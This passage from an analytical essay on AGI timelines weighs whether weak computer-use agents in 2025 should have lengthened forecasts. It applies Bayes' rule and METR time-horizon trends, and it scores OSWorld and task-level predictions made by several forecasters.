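Ege Erdil, formerly of Mechanize and now at Google DeepMind, remained unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that better software, with roughly the same chips and data, would set off a runaway acceleration within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about how far AI research can speed itself up, and the 2025 OSWorld scores have little bearing on that question.

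### Can AI get around the screen with code?

Kokotajlo's reply works only if AI can do research without first becoming good at using graphical interfaces. That seems largely true of AI research. Researchers write code, start experiments from a command line and read the results as numbers or text. An agent can do all of that through files and commands. It may need to look at a chart, but it can open the image without clicking through a program.

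In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. None of the reasons he and his colleagues list for the change concerns computer use. They include faster growth in METR's time horizons for software tasks and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

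Karpathy's objection was to the models' coding ability. Coding models had been of little help with a small, unusual program he had just written for building a chatbot. For example, they kept trying to replace his own method of coordinating eight chips with the standard one. He took this as a reason for longer timelines, because new AI research consists largely of code that nobody has written before.

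Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how Karpathy reversed his view of agents two months later. But it was their coding that impressed him, so his change of mind isn't evidence that they had become good at using screens.

Elsewhere in the economy, code can replace much of the clicking. By 2026, GPT-5.5 did as well on OSWorld through commands and scripts as through the screen. A company can also ask programmers or coding agents to build an API for a program that lacks one. Coding agents might also remove the bottleneck, since they can create the practice tasks that computer-use agents need. If so, slow progress in computer use in 2025 would have delayed AI's effects on the economy less than the sceptics thought.

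### What code leaves out

Some programs are still hard to connect to through an API. A company can build a connection to its own stock system, but not to somebody else's website. The customer that tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property portals could hardly ask every owner for an API. Old software, remote desktops and sites that block automated access cause similar problems.

Visual work is another difficult case. An agent can produce slides or edit a video by writing code, but it still has to look at the result and judge whether it is good. As the agent gets better at code, this judgment increasingly becomes the limiting factor. Patel's complaint that AI can't replace his video editor is about taste and knowledge of the audience, which an API wouldn't supply.

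Code also doesn't provide the missing context in Epoch AI's emails, and it can't do physical work without robots. Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A lab that automated all its programming would still need to learn how much of the messy work its models could do.

Even very capable AI might change employment gradually. Karpathy expected call centres to give AI 80% of the work and pass the other 20% to people, who would each supervise several AIs. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

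Patel argues that slow adoption doesn't explain AI's limited use so far. Firms hire skilled people all the time, and he thinks an AI that was really like a skilled person would be easier to hire, since it could read a company's files in minutes. If he is right, slow adoption is a sign that current AI lacks something that skilled people have. But his argument is about AGI that can already learn on the job, so it doesn't show how quickly firms would adopt an excellent automated researcher that couldn't.

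The route through code therefore answers sceptics of short timelines better on AI research than on the wider economy. Through coding, AI could plausibly transform AI research while still being clumsy with office software. But to transform the wider economy soon afterwards, that research would have to produce systems that can handle the remaining work, which Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts.

### How much should the 2025 gap change anyone's mind?

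Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that short timelines are right, $L$ the hypothesis that AGI is further off, and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

The left side is the odds on short timelines after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If that ratio is near 1, the evidence should not change the odds much.

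Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far off. They also think there was a 90% chance of seeing unreliable agents in 2025 if AGI is far off, and a 70% chance if it is near. Seeing unreliable agents then lowers their confidence in short timelines from 50% to 44%. If they replace the 70% with 20%, because they think agents would probably have been reliable by 2025 if AGI were near, their confidence falls to 18%.

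The higher figure seems closer to what people with short timelines expected. *AI 2027* predicted "stumbling agents" for mid-2025, and Kokotajlo agreed with Patel that end-to-end tax work was about three years away. Aschenbrenner predicted a drop-in worker for 2027. However, *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, when agents were already visibly doing badly, so it deserves only limited credit for predicting that they would struggle that summer.

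Anyone who counts the failures of 2025 as evidence must also count the results that followed. The table adds two later results to the example. All the percentages are illustrative, and each likelihood is conditional on the earlier results.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far off | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 50% |
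| Agents are unreliable in 2025 | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |
| They pass the students on OSWorld by spring 2026 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 54% |
| They still leave most hours-long tasks unfinished in mid-2026 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 47% |

With these figures, the whole record of computer use barely changes the reader's initial view of AGI timelines. Other figures would give a different answer, but the 2025 gap alone justifies a large change only if one believes it could not have occurred under short timelines. The rapid catch-up on short tasks may deserve even less weight than it has in the table, because Epoch AI also expected it while arguing for caution.

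Broader measures of AI progress probably deserve more weight than progress in screen use, but their evidence is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, the best-known short-timelines forecast. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

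The most informative evidence would come from a question on which the two sides made different predictions. In 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was four years later. Suppose that at the end of 2028 no AI can join a firm without special training and match a human colleague after six months. If that outcome had a 30% chance under short timelines and a 90% chance under long ones, it would lower a person's confidence in short timelines from 50% to 25%, a much larger change than the failures of 2025 justified.

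## Which forecasts about computer use have come true?

Most forecasters who predicted specific OSWorld scores came close, and the least accurate was about six months too early. Forecasts about whole jobs, such as doing someone's taxes, are harder to judge, and most of their deadlines have not yet passed.

### OSWorld scores

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for Operator. It also forecast that the leading company would have a model scoring 80% in December 2025, and that the public would have one in April 2026. Companies rarely publish scores for unreleased models, so outsiders can check the April date but not the December one.

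Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked people to predict the year's best benchmark scores. The best OSWorld score when the survey opened was 24.5%. The median forecast for OSWorld, from 352 people, was 60%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI itself had predicted 85% by the end of the year. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, users of the forecasting site expected a top score of 87.4% before September 2026.

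| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 65% | End of August 2025 | About 60% in August, 70% on 3 October |
| AI Digest survey | 60% | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI | 85% | End of 2025 | 72.6%, then 85.0% in June 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | 80%, public model | April 2026 | 83.4% in May 2026 |
| Metaculus | 87.4% | End of August 2026 | 90.2% by early August |

The best general model scored about 86%, slightly below the Metaculus forecast. If specialised agents also count, the forecast was slightly low.

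How late the 65% forecast was depends on what "mid-2025" means. A forum post from mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), reported a best score of 45.2% and guessed that agents would need six months instead of three to reach 65%. Stretching the whole AI 2027 scenario by the same factor would move self-improving AI from June 2027 to 2029. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, but agreed that the results favoured slightly longer timelines.

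An agent passed 65% on 3 October, so the six-month guess was exactly right. If the deadline was the end of August, the agent took 183 days instead of 150, or 22% longer than forecast. Stretching the scenario by 22% moves self-improving AI only to about the end of 2027. A disagreement over one word therefore changes the extrapolated date by about 20 months, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from a single benchmark.

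Two things also complicate the October result. First, it came from a Simular agent that had GPT-5 make ten attempts at each task and then chose among them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only about 62% four days earlier. Second, XLANG Lab had revised OSWorld since the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treats the two versions as interchangeable, but a commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the old version and 35.8% on the new one, and estimated that the best agent would still have scored only about 56% on the old test. Operator's score, however, fell from 38% to 31%, so "about a month late" seems fair, though it can't be proved.

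Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of the agents held up better than their numerical forecast. They had written that agents would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", and that computer-using assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage". In their own grading, they judged both predictions broadly accurate.

Forecasts for coding were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 80.9%. The same respondents underestimated progress on computer use, whereas the sceptics' account would suggest the opposite pattern. This may be partly because coding scores were already high and had less room to rise.

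Survey respondents who forecast low OSWorld scores tended to argue that language models struggle with images. Those who forecast high scores saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more work would solve. Epoch AI thinks the worry about images was overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the GUI. If so, a respondent could have been right about the models' poor vision and still have predicted too low a score.

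Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so the results are little help in deciding whose AGI forecasts to trust. Epoch AI notes that people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly can still have long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

### METR's trend and the results of 2026

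METR did not forecast a time horizon for computer use in 2026, but its trend is easy to extend. In March 2025, according to METR, agents' horizons on screen tasks were about 50 times shorter than horizons in other domains, which were around 100 minutes. That gives about two minutes. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$h = 2\text{ minutes}\times 2^{m/d}$$

Doubling every four months gives a time horizon of 32 minutes by July 2026, while doubling every seven months, the long-run rate for software, gives about 10 minutes. These figures can be tested against OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of longer tasks. METR's formula converts each horizon into the share of tasks that agents should complete, if we treat every task as taking 1.6 hours and assume a slope of 0.6.

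| Growth since March 2025 | Predicted for May 2026 | Predicted for July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| Doubling every seven months | 10% | 12% |
| Doubling every four months | 22% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, completed 20.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed either 31.4% or 44.3%, depending on which result on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard is used. Both models' scores are much closer to the four-month prediction than to the seven-month one. The leaderboard doesn't give dates for Opus 5's scores, but the four-month prediction for September is still only 34%. Opus 5's scores imply a horizon of 39 to 74 minutes.

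This agreement is only suggestive, because the start and end of the trend come from different tests. OSWorld 2.0 measures task length by how long skilled people take, rather than newcomers, and it grades more strictly. Both differences would tend to make progress look slower, so the real growth may have been faster.

The estimated horizon also depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.3, Opus 5's lower score implies a horizon of only 16 minutes. METR's range of two to six months per doubling allows a horizon of anything from 13 minutes to more than eight hours by July 2026, so almost any steady improvement would fit it. The results are strong evidence against stagnation, but a weak test of any particular doubling time.

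METR also made a forecast that isn't due yet. In July 2025, it said that even in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might grow towards days or weeks within five years. From a one-hour horizon in the summer of 2026, reaching a 40-hour working week would take a little over five doublings. Computer use would reach that length around spring or early summer 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in the second half of 2029 if it doubled every seven.

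### Will AI do your taxes by the end of 2026?

In May 2025, Sholto Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had expected agents to be "a little bit better at computer use" by then. He called the shortfall temporary. He also predicted that, between the end of 2025 and May 2026, coding agents could do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. That forecast came true on time, at least if succeeding half the time is enough. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 12 hours.

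Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken made a bolder forecast about computer use. According to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, they expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search through email, Slack messages and Amazon orders and write to people for missing invoices. It would decide which purchases were business expenses, ask the user about doubtful cases and file the return with the IRS.

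The deadline is less than four weeks away, and the forecast will probably fail. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 is a similar but smaller job, and the agent made mistakes when filing it. The best agents seem to finish only about half of the tasks on that benchmark. If collecting a year's records takes a person eight hours, METR's formula suggests that an agent with a one-hour horizon would do the whole job correctly about one time in seven.

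That estimate could be too pessimistic, because tax forms are standardised and a company could train an agent on thousands of invented households. But one successful return wouldn't confirm a forecast about reliable agents. A convincing test would need many returns with messy records, and an accountant to check for missed deductions and false claims.

Patel said he would bet against Douglas and Bricken, and he gave even odds for 2028. But his forecast was about a harder job, doing his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. An agent could therefore handle ordinary personal returns in 2027 without proving Patel's date wrong.

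He chose 2028 by comparing computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, an early language model from 2019. The four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would suggest 2029, but he thought that extra computing power and researchers might make up for the shortage of training data. METR's trend points to a similar date. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, they would complete week-long jobs half the time by about mid-2028 and 80% of the time by early 2029, though a business owner would presumably want higher reliability than that for taxes.

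Patel also predicted "really cool" computer-use demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, comparing them to GPT-3, which he considered impressive but not very useful in practice. He was right that agents would become impressive but too pessimistic about repetitive work. GPT-5.4 was already useful to the customer that tried it on property-tax portals.

### Parties, weddings and video games

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. The agent would have to find a date, send invitations, track the replies, and order food and a cake within a budget. She gave a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100, including negotiating with caterers and photographers.

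Cotra scored both forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She said it was unclear whether an AI had organised a party, but leaned towards GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment that none had, over Claude Fable's that one probably had without anybody documenting it. AI clearly could not yet organise a wedding, and she expected poor reliability and judgment to be serious obstacles. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics was roughly on track. That fits the sceptics' view that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check, although it doesn't show that progress on errands was falling behind expectations.

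Forecasts with probabilities need different scoring from forecasts of a single number. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra's party forecast will score 0.04 if AI can organise the party by the deadline and 0.64 if it can't. Patel's even-odds forecast will score 0.25 whatever happens by the end of 2028, so we will learn little from it about his skill as a forecaster.

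Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would do the whole job of moving a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's own website, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. ChatGPT's Atlas browser had managed part of the job but handled the footnotes badly. To count as a success, the result must be good enough for the writer to be willing to use it, which is a stricter test than a partial score. Even so, the 2028 date looks cautious given how much agents have improved on short tasks.

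*AI 2027* also predicted that the leading agent of early 2026 would be "bad at even simple long-horizon tasks", such as beating unfamiliar video games. That seems about right. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 but needed about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours. Agents with software built for the card game Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

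### Did any sceptic predict stagnation?

The leading sceptics predicted that progress would be slow but would continue. Patel expected agents to take two years longer than Douglas and Bricken expected, and Karpathy expected solving the main problems to take about a decade. Neither forecast has failed. Lee even assumed that developers would fix agents' slowness and mistakes.

Ruthenis came closest to predicting stagnation, but his prediction was about work that is hard to check. A script can check OSWorld's tasks, so his claim was compatible with rising scores there. Better evidence against him would be an agent that learned a kind of work for which nobody had built practice tasks.

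Ege Erdil's view is harder to judge. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected general agency and common sense to improve much more slowly than mathematics or coding, and he saw no reliable benchmark for general agency. Without one, OSWorld scores can't show that he was wrong or serve as evidence that he was right.

In 2025, one commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* thought OSWorld scores might level off around 70%, because the test's scripts expected websites to stay the same while the real sites kept changing. That forecast was wrong, as scores had passed 80% by May 2026. But it was based on faults in the test, and XLANG Lab had repaired many of them in July 2025.
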